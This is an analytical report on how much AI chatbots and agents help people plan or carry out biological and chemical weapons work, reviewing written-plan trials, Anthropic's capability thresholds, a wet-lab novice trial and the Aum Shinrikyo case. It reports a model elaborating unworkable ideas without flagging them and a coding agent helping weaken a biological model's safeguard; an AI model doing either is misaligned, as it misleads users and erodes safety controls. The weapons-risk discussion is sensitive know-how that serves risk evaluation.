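Researchers have tested how well chatbots can help someone with a biological project on paper, both by answering questions and by helping to choose a route and write a complete plan. The leading models now answer difficult biology questions better than most specialists, but the plans people write with them still contain mistakes that would make the plans fail. This is partly due to a weakness in the models and partly because one mistake can ruin a plan, while someone can score well on a test despite some wrong answers.

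### Two trials from 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of the first trials of written plans, run at RAND. Twelve three-person teams played groups planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, four also had one chatbot, and four also had another. Each member could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts then scored how workable the plans were.

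Teams using one of the two chatbots scored slightly lower on average than the internet-only teams, and teams using the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain both. The plans had serious flaws whether or not the team had used a chatbot.

OpenAI published a larger trial the same month in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and everyone wrote answers to the five tasks whose scores Walsh later multiplied together. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher. For completeness, the differences were 0.82 and 0.41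 points. None of these differences was statistically significant either.

Trials of this size can easily miss a real benefit. With 25 experts in each group, OpenAI's trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. RAND's had only four teams in each condition, so it could reliably detect only a very large difference. The experts in OpenAI's trial gained more than the students, but that could also be due to chance.

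The RAND result is also limited because the teams used public versions of the chatbots, which refused some of their requests. Nobody can tell whether a chatbot failed to help because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused to answer. OpenAI avoided much of this problem by giving its experts a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. Both trials used models from 2023. Their null results were reasonable evidence that the chatbots of that year did not make a dramatic difference, but they are very weak evidence about current models, because models have since gone from trailing virologists on troubleshooting questions to scoring far above them.

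### Novices who beat the experts

The trial that Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026 consisted mostly of questions with right answers. It covered eight sets of biology tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. The ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with models and working with only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The 47 with technical backgrounds each worked under only one condition. Participants in the model condition could put the same question to several leading models of mid-2025 and compare the answers.

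The models raised novices' accuracy roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%, which is a very large effect. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds rose from one right answer for every nineteen wrong to one for about every five. Even allowing for chance, they probably rose by a factor of at least 2.6.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet only and 27.7% with models, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. Expert scores were available for four of the eight sets, and novices with models beat the experts on all but molecular biology, where they scored 25.3% against the experts' 32.5%. Years of training therefore no longer guarantee an advantage on written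 questions of this kind, but because the experts had a short time limit, these scores do not show that a novice with a chatbot could replace a virologist.

The models made no clear difference on one of the tasks most like planning, a long virology design problem. Novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave both groups the key scientific paper. If so, much of a model's usual contribution is finding the right source. But the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and the models sometimes refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others.

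Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain of an answer, novices with models scored about 45% on average, and those without models scored about 35%. Overconfidence matters more in a project than in a test, because a person who is certain of a wrong step will build the next steps on it.

### Why the models did better alone

On most of the tests, the best model alone beat the novices using models. It scored 49.2% on molecular biology, nearly twice the novices' score, and 60.5% on a set of practical research questions, where the novices scored 42.2%. The novices would therefore have scored higher on these tests if they had copied the model's answers.

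Zhang and colleagues found that 83% of the participants with models tried to check the models' answers, and that about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A beginner who overrules a better-informed adviser will usually make the answer worse, even though checking an adviser's work is normally good practice.

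The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps with open-ended questions. But the researchers stopped using the exam early because a few participants had found questions from it posted online in full, so this result is weak evidence.

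A model's own test score overstates what a novice can currently get from it, so companies that report only such scores exaggerate the immediate danger. But this gap could close without any improvement in the models if people learned to rely on them more or handed over the whole task. On these tests the novices contributed little that the models lacked, so their inexperience offers only limited protection when a model can do the work from beginning to end on a computer.

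Participants also misjudged how the models helped them. They most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful kind of help, and only 12% named error detection. But answers written with models were 37 percentage points more likely to correct a major error, while models made no significant difference to how often participants explained things independently. Noticing failures early also saved the most time in the earlier five-step example.

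Some participants had experience testing language models, so ordinary novices might do worse. Zhang and colleagues also could not hide from participants which condition they were in, and people who expect a tool to help may try harder with it. These problems could explain part of the effect, but probably not most of it. Refusals did not hold participants back much, since about 90% of those with models gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty.

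### Eighteen places to fail

Anthropic has run trials closer to RAND's, in which people write a whole plan. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April, describes one in which biologists wrote a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. The method was already in the scientific literature. The participants had doctorate-level training but no background in weapons or defence, and each had 16 hours.

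Graders marked the protocols out of 96 points. They also checked 18 critical places where a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. The table gives the average number of these critical failures.

| Who wrote the protocol | Protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
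| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. It is harder to say how much the models themselves were improving. Biologists using Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than those using the older Opus 4.5. This may be partly because the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the others had three. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since these were groups of ten.

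Nobody produced a complete protocol. The best one written with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures, as many as the best one written with Opus 4.6. The best result arguably matters more than the average, because someone planning an attack needs only one protocol that works.

A rough calculation suggests that flawless protocols would be rare. With an average of 4.3 failures in 18 places, the biologists got each place right about 76% of the time. If the places were independent and equally hard, the chance of getting all 18 right would be 0.76¹⁸, or about 0.7%. For Opus 4.6 the same calculation gives about 0.03%. By this estimate, making one-third fewer mistakes makes a flawless protocol about 27 times as likely, though still very unlikely. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable, and at 1.8 about 15% of protocols would be flawless. Mistakes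 could therefore decline for a long time with little visible effect before flawless protocols quickly became more common.

The same arithmetic partly explains the contrast with knowledge tests. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' 22.1%, and 81% and 94% on two long automated virology tasks. But an adviser who is right three times out of four will still spoil nearly every protocol with 18 places to fail, unless the reader can find and correct the mistakes. Most of the biologists in the trial could not, despite their doctorates. Anthropic adds that even someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which is difficult for experts.

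The model working alone did about as well as the better half of the biologists who used it. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding and extends it from novices answering questions to trained biologists writing protocols. However, the result comes from only five attempts, and each still contained three to five critical failures.

### What the reviewers complained about

The experts who tested Mythos Preview said the model had poor judgement about which ideas were worth pursuing. Better knowledge would gradually remove scattered mistakes, but it might not fix this weakness.

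Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to work with the model on biological scenarios and rate how much it helped. The scale ran from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific, usable information and saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the biologists gave it a 3, equivalent to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4.

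The specialists liked the AI's speed and breadth. It could do weeks of reading across several disciplines in one session. Several independently observed that it helped users most with the subjects they knew least about. But one warned that people are bad at noticing errors outside their own field, so the help may have looked better than it was.

Their most common complaint was over-engineering. The model tended to suggest elaborate approaches instead of simple, practical ones, and one reviewer said that some of its technical suggestions would guarantee failure. It also stated guesses as confidently as established steps. When a user proposed something that could not work, it usually developed the idea further instead of pointing out the problem. This would do more harm than good at the start of a project, when most ideas are bad.

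These are failures of planning, like the LabBench agents' poor choices of what to do next.

In another Anthropic trial, ten biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to construct a catastrophic scenario with Mythos Preview. All ten used the model, so outside experts had to judge its contribution from the finished plans. They found no plan that both relied heavily on the model and was likely to succeed, and they thought the results were about the same as with earlier models. By contrast, the specialists who rated the model could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities people already have. On this evidence, it can do much of a specialist's reading, but the specialist still has to reject its bad ideas.

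### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic uses results like these to decide whether a model has crossed either of two thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns help for better-equipped groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, with novel weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

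Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos Preview had crossed the first threshold, CB-1, but applied the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. Nobody had shown that a science graduate could make a weapon with the model's help. Everyone in Anthropic's written trials had a doctorate, so the trials did not test the group that CB-1 describes. The company reasoned that before a model can help a beginner make a weapon, it must be able to combine published information and give the guidance a typical expert would give. Mythos Preview could do this, which makes it plausible that the model had crossed CB-1 but does not prove it.

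In April Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading of CB-2's original wording, many models already gave expert teams "significant help" simply by making them more productive. The company had meant something much larger, like continuous access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text. It had done so by the time it released Claude Opus 4.8 in May, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the changes to the policy. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic treats the threshold as a question of whether a model can functionally replace rare expert talent.

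In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents at length, objects to the change. He argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and therefore weakens the policy, although the system card called the change a clarification. He writes that the lack of a brilliant virologist is one of many barriers to a novel weapon, which together form a defence in depth. He also presumes that a well-funded state with a group of second-tier virologists would have a chance of success.

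Whether he is right depends largely on how much the steps differ in difficulty. If one step is thousands of times harder than the rest, as Montague argued, and only a few people in the world can do it, then Anthropic is asking the right question. If a project instead has many moderately difficult steps, a model that made each of them somewhat easier could raise the chance of success several times over without replacing any rare expert. The new threshold would miss that increase, so it would be too lenient if the danger lies in getting many ordinary things right rather than in exceptional judgement.

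### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Since then, Anthropic has treated its leading models as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2, with varying confidence. The judgement that a model did not meet CB-2 was much less clear than before for Claude Mythos 5, whose *System Card* (2026) came out in June. Anthropic thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In one paper exercise, teams of general biologists using the model did better than teams of specialists.

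The model's successor, Mythos 5.1, had similar weaknesses. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of that model's system card, reports that experts found Mythos 5.1 could complete most steps and left only narrow gaps, but did not consider it equal to a world-leading expert. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same assessment of that model, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limited Opus 5.5's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.

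Anthropic's latest assessment was of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it launched on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes another exercise on paper, in which participants had 16 hours to work on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Anthropic again decided that the model did not reach CB-2.

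Graders estimated that the participants' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 on feasibility. The card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and overestimating how new a minor variation was.

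The estimated time saved had therefore nearly doubled, while the feasibility scores stayed low. Getting an unworkable plan in two days instead of fifteen is of little use to someone who cannot tell that it is unworkable, but an expert who can tell has thirteen days left to improve it or try another. This may be why the highest-rated report in the exercise came from a team of bacteriophage experts.

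Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed the verdict. He thinks the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by intuition. He also doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

### How much a few experts can tell

Outside reviewers who accepted the verdict on Mythos 5.1 still worried that it rested on so few people. They thought some evaluations might have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing how much the model could help with chemical weapons. They also objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological findings for the model, although it had let outsiders review other kinds of risk.

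The panel's small size matters more when a model is close to the threshold. Anthropic would have treated top ratings from at least a third of the experts as a meaningful sign that Mythos Preview had CB-2 ability. If exactly a third of all qualified experts would give that rating, a random panel of twelve would produce fewer than four top ratings, and so miss the signal, about 39% of the time. The chance of getting no top ratings at all would be less than 1%. Nobody gave Mythos Preview the top rating, so a panel of about a dozen was probably large enough to place it below the threshold. A panel of that size would be much less reliable for a model like Mythos 5, on which the judgement was closer.

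Even with more experts, feasibility scores would still be opinions, because reviewers cannot safely carry out a plan to see whether it works, and they may share the same blind spots. The published trials may also underestimate what a patient and capable group could produce. Anthropic's participants had 16 hours to write a plan, while a real team could spend months on one and show each draft to several models.

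### When the agent does the design work

Nearly all these trials assume that a person reads what a model writes and then acts on it. That assumption is becoming outdated for work done entirely on a computer. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black point out in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published by the research organisation GovAI, that AI agents can now carry out some biological design work themselves.

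Righetti and colleagues argue that AI agents blur a division specialists used to make between two kinds of risk. Chatbots were expected to make existing knowledge easier for novices to use, while specialised biological models, such as those that predict protein shapes, were expected to help experts design new things. Novices could do little with the specialised models because running them took training, but agents can run them on the user's behalf. In one peaceful example, agents built a series of such tools into a system that designed working nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Agents also help experts, because they can generate and compare far more designs than a person would have time for. Righetti and colleagues also found that a coding agent made it easier for someone without a biology background to weaken a safeguard on one of these specialised models, though they judge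 the resulting risk to be low.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on this kind of work using a problem from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. The model had to learn from a small set of measurements and then design RNA sequences that would perform better. Dyno had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market in the field. Over eight attempts, the model's average result was better than those of three-quarters of the participants, though the best of them still beat it. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suspected that models would do even better if Anthropic gave them as many resources as the human participants had.

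When an agent does a step itself instead of writing a plan for it, it matters much less whether the user understands the instructions, and the user's poor judgement has fewer chances to spoil the result. This removes some of the need for skill, but only for steps that need no laboratory. Somebody still has to plan, which includes deciding what to design and recognising whether the result is worth making. Anthropic regards success on the Dyno problem as necessary but insufficient for designing novel biological sequences, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would add that design is just the first stage of making a weapon.

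Agents may also lack data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that the computing to train AlphaFold 2, the model that transformed the prediction of protein shapes, cost about $1 million. The public collection of protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. Righetti and colleagues are unsure whether harmful designs would depend as heavily on new data. For designs that do, even an agent that writes excellent code would have to wait for someone to make the measurements.

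## What AI adds at the laboratory bench

Making measurements takes hands-on skill, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that written advice can teach it. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do in synthetic biology, ran the largest trial of this question so far. Novices with chatbots did slightly better at most steps than novices with only the internet, but were no more likely to complete all the main tasks. Researchers who later read the participants' notebooks found that in the first count too many failures had been attributed to poor laboratory skill and too few to wrong choices.

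### Goals without instructions

Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. It randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Everyone took safety training and a four-hour course on using chatbots. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

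In the warm-up task, participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. Three core tasks followed: keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. In a fifth task, they measured genetic material. The core tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, the ability that worries Esvelt. But the virus Active Site chose cannot reproduce on its own, and scientists generally consider it easier to make than influenza.

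Participants were told what to produce but not how to make it. They had to find a method, learn to use the machines, and pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The trial therefore tested some planning as well as manual skill. Participants could try as often as they liked. They could read online forums but not post, and the organisers blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help. The models ran without the filters that usually block dangerous biology questions, so refusals should have mattered less than in RAND's trial of written plans.

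The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Active Site had registered its main measure of success in advance. It lowered the standard for the virus task after the trial, but before the researchers learned who had been in which group.

### Four people against five

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four participants with AI models completed all three core tasks, the study's main measure, compared with five without them. The table also gives the success rate for each task.

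| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

Four people finished with models and five without, a difference too small to show much. Two more finishers would have put the model group ahead, at 7.8%. The result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of completing the core tasks by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

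When Active Site chose the size of the trial, it assumed that many more participants would finish, about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the model group. With so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and would have missed a tripling about a quarter of the time. So the main result is fairly good evidence against a very large benefit, but it does not show that the models were useless.

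If success at one task were unrelated to success at another, multiplying the success rates would predict that about 2% of the model group and 1% of the internet-only group would complete all three core tasks. The actual rates were several times higher, partly because only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt the virus task. The higher rates also suggest that a few capable people did well at everything, as in the earlier five-step example with people of mixed ability.

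The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in ability between people. They estimated that AI models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% chance that the AI models helped at all. Because they devised this analysis after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence than a planned test. The estimate is well below the gain that Zhang and colleagues found on written tasks with AI models of the same period.

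The benefit was clearest in cell culture. If models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap in their favour at least this large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 62.5% without. This gap was wider and met the threshold. Participants with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. But the researchers compared the groups on several tasks, which made it more likely that at least one would show a benefit by chance.

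The internet-only result for cell culture may be more important. People normally learn from an experienced colleague how to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy. The researchers therefore expected novices to struggle, but more than half taught themselves in eight weeks without a chatbot or a teacher. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks. The low success rates for the DNA and virus tasks show that the rest of the work was much harder.

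The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them and behind only at the final step of the DNA task. Because the same people attempt the steps of a task in order, a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at later steps even if the models give no further help. After accounting for the order of the steps, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

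None of this tested integration. Active Site supplied the materials and the laboratory, which someone working alone would have to set up. It also kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to use the product of one stage to start the next. Most participants never fully faced the problem of local conditions that delayed Stepnogorsk.

### What the novices thought of the chatbots

Participants with access to models averaged about 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. This fits Collins's account of somatic knowledge, since a beginner can copy a movement from a video.

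Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with chatbots came to think the chatbots helped less, while those without became more convinced that chatbots would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the chatbot users were probably disappointed with the chatbots rather than with the work.

People who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The extra use may still have helped, because people who are stuck ask more questions than people who are doing well, and this could hide a benefit. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a picture, although many laboratory problems are easier to show than to describe. Some of these people may have got less from the models than more practised users would have.

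### Wrong choices in the notebooks

The DNA task was the only one at which the model group did worse. Participants first had to choose which of the supplied pieces of DNA to use and which method would join them. They could do this entirely on a computer, and a good chatbot should be able to help with it. According to the original count, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 (about 21%) went on to succeed, so it looked as though most people knew what to do but failed at the laboratory work.

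In November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, published a recount. They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the participants' notebooks, 27 people used the wrong materials in their final attempt and another four used the right materials with the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded.

| Outcome of the DNA task for the 77 people with models | Original count | Recount |
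|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Made a wrong choice | 4 | 31 |
| Chose correctly but did not succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The recount gives 12 successes out of 29, or 41%, nearly double the original figure. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 44 appeared in the first count to have failed at the laboratory work, but only 17 clearly did in the recount. The other 31 were attempting something that could not have worked, however skilled they were.

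Many of these wrong choices probably came from the chatbots. The trial's researchers had already noticed that the models often recommended the wrong materials for this task, and that people who used them requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. This fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning that a beginner cannot spot a critical error in a chatbot's advice. A model can stop making such errors as it improves, but a user's lack of manual skill would remain.

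The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able, and some of those who chose wrongly would have failed at the laboratory work even with the right choice. On the generous assumption that all 31 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 13 more people would have completed the task. That would raise the model group's success rate from 16% to about 32%, compared with 18% for the internet-only group. These counts cover only the people with models, so they do not show whether the internet-only group chose any better. The notebooks also cannot show whether someone followed bad advice, misunderstood good advice or ignored it.

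Even if better choices had let everyone in the model group complete the DNA task, no more than about 14 people could have completed all three tasks, because only about that many succeeded at the virus task. The limit might have been somewhat higher if people had spent less time on failed attempts at the DNA task and more on the virus task.

Rodriguez and colleagues contrast a mid-2025 model that recommended the wrong materials and method with a 2026 model that recommended the right ones. They think a future trial could find more uplift because of such improvements. This is reasonable, but we can't tell from correct answers to old questions what a new group of novices would ask, or whether they would follow the advice.

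### A pilot at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory has run a much smaller trial, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The work took about three days, and everyone was allowed two attempts.

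Three of the five people with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. After the second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three, but the individual attempts it describes add up to two. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which may have hidden part of the model's effect.

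The researchers' observations are more useful than the scores. In early tests they used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features, because they expected beginners to prefer spoken and visual help. The volunteers found it distracting and went back to text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none, a small example of how general advice lacks local knowledge. The later model seemed to avoid this mistake, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

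Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a trial cannot show much benefit from a model if most people succeed without one. The Active Site trial shows that a task can also be too hard. If almost nobody completes it even with a model, researchers learn little from the completions. The Los Alamos team also suggests dividing the work into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before, which avoids both problems. The team thinks researchers should give up on statistical significance in such trials and concentrate on describing what people do. That seems too pessimistic, because Active Site's data on separate tasks and steps were informative, but the SecureBio and RAND recount shows how much a success rate can leave out when nobody has read the notebooks.

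### What forecasters expected

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares their median predictions with the results.

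| Who completed all three core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' prediction | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters' prediction | 16% | 8% |
| All forecasters' prediction | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, mostly because they expected novices to do well even without AI. Like the former weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed, they may have overlooked skills they use without thinking. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups could be partly due to chance.

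The results changed the forecasters' views of the danger only a little. They had also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 did not change them. The small change makes sense, because an outbreak could start in a professional laboratory, and the trial did not measure how often that might happen.

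Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to suppose that a later trial found 25% of novices succeeding with models and 5% without. Their median estimate for 2028 then rose to 0.7%. Few of them expected such a result soon. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, they predicted a success rate of 7% with models, rising to 11% by 2030. The middle half of the 2026 predictions ran from 6% to 7.5%, and one more participant finishing would change the success rate by about as much as the width of that range. The forecasters were probably too confident, especially since they did not yet know how many failures in the DNA task had come from wrong choices that newer models might prevent.

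### Newer models and experts

Nobody appears to have published a comparable hands-on trial with 2026 models, or one with experts. The Active Site results are therefore still the best evidence about novices at the bench, but they describe models that are now more than a year old. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on newer ones, and 44% had largely disappeared while another 34% had weakened. Many of the findings that disappeared were about mistakes newer models no longer make, like the bad advice in the DNA task. Findings about how people use a chatbot may last longer, because people's manual skills and habits don't improve with each new model.

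Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has done hands-on research with novices but has published little of it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to AI. This is hard to interpret without figures for a group that had no AI, because more than half of Active Site's internet-only group succeeded at cell culture. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* does give a comparison for written work. Non-experts who used models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. The institute checked selected protocols in a real laboratory, which confirmed that the instructions could work but did not show that the novices could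 carry them out.

Trials are scarce partly because AI companies release models faster than anyone can test them this way. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published one of its researchers' lessons from helping to run the Active Site trial. Four leading models came out during the trial, and companies often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on every model. This would work only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the model and can run it themselves.

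Time and scarce experience were bigger obstacles to the trial than money. It took a team of four more than a year, and few people have run such a study. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions. METR advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones take months to develop.

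Trials with experts would be even harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and if they are trying to make something new, there may be no agreed standard of success. The research could also produce dangerous knowledge, so it would need closer supervision. Yet the bakery example suggests that AI is most likely to have a large effect when experts use it. Active Site hopes to extend its method to people such as doctoral students.

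Future users may also do less of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and direct the machines that carry it out. The person making the request needs less skill than someone working at a bench. But skilled people built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, and stepped in when equipment failed. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells, and its designers did not test what a novice could do with it.

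## Chemistry: published knowledge, controlled materials and production

German chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s, and several governments later made them in bulk. Much of the basic chemistry has been in libraries for decades, yet terrorists have rarely killed many people with chemical weapons. Anyone who thinks the danger lies in facts has to explain why. Part of the reason must be that guns and bombs are easier to get, but even the group that tried hardest, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, had a great deal of trouble.

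Chemical weapons, unlike the viruses that worry Esvelt, do not reproduce. A small sample of a contagious virus could start an epidemic, but a chemical harms only the people it reaches, so an attacker who wants to kill on a large scale has to produce and deliver a lot of it.

### One cult, two programmes

Aum began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should hasten the end of the world. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* regards the cult's interest in plasma guns and earthquake machines as closer to science fiction, but finds that its work on chemical and biological weapons was largely grounded in science. Its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. Asahara eventually suspected that American warnings about bioterrorism were meant to trick groups like his into unproductive work. The cult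 then released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that the Tokyo attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500.

The cult's biological and chemical programmes had the same leader, money and secrecy, so comparing them helps to separate the difficulty of the science from the faults of the group. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the main study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which drew on interviews with former leaders of the cult. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), an account of the study's launch, quotes Danzig as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe".

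The comparison is imperfect because the two programmes had different people. The head of the biological work had trained as a virologist and had little feel for bacteria, while the chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry. A cult with a good bacteriologist and a mediocre chemist might have had different results. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's project, thinks the biological programme had so many problems that solving any one would not have saved it.

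The shortage of skill was therefore worst in biology, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that living agents are hard to work with. In chemistry, the cult's trained staff could make a nerve agent, much as the self-taught Norwegian bomber managed difficult chemistry alone. But the cult also built a factory to make sarin by the ton, and it never produced close to that much. Running a chemical plant requires different skills from laboratory work and an organisation that can combine those skills.

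Aum's management was poor. About a dozen senior members did much of the work themselves, including driving the trucks, and they often exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. A leader who isn't told that a step has failed cannot change course, which supports the view that planning and integration are the barrier. The cult's short attention span, which Bleek also noticed in its attempts to buy military equipment, supports this view too.

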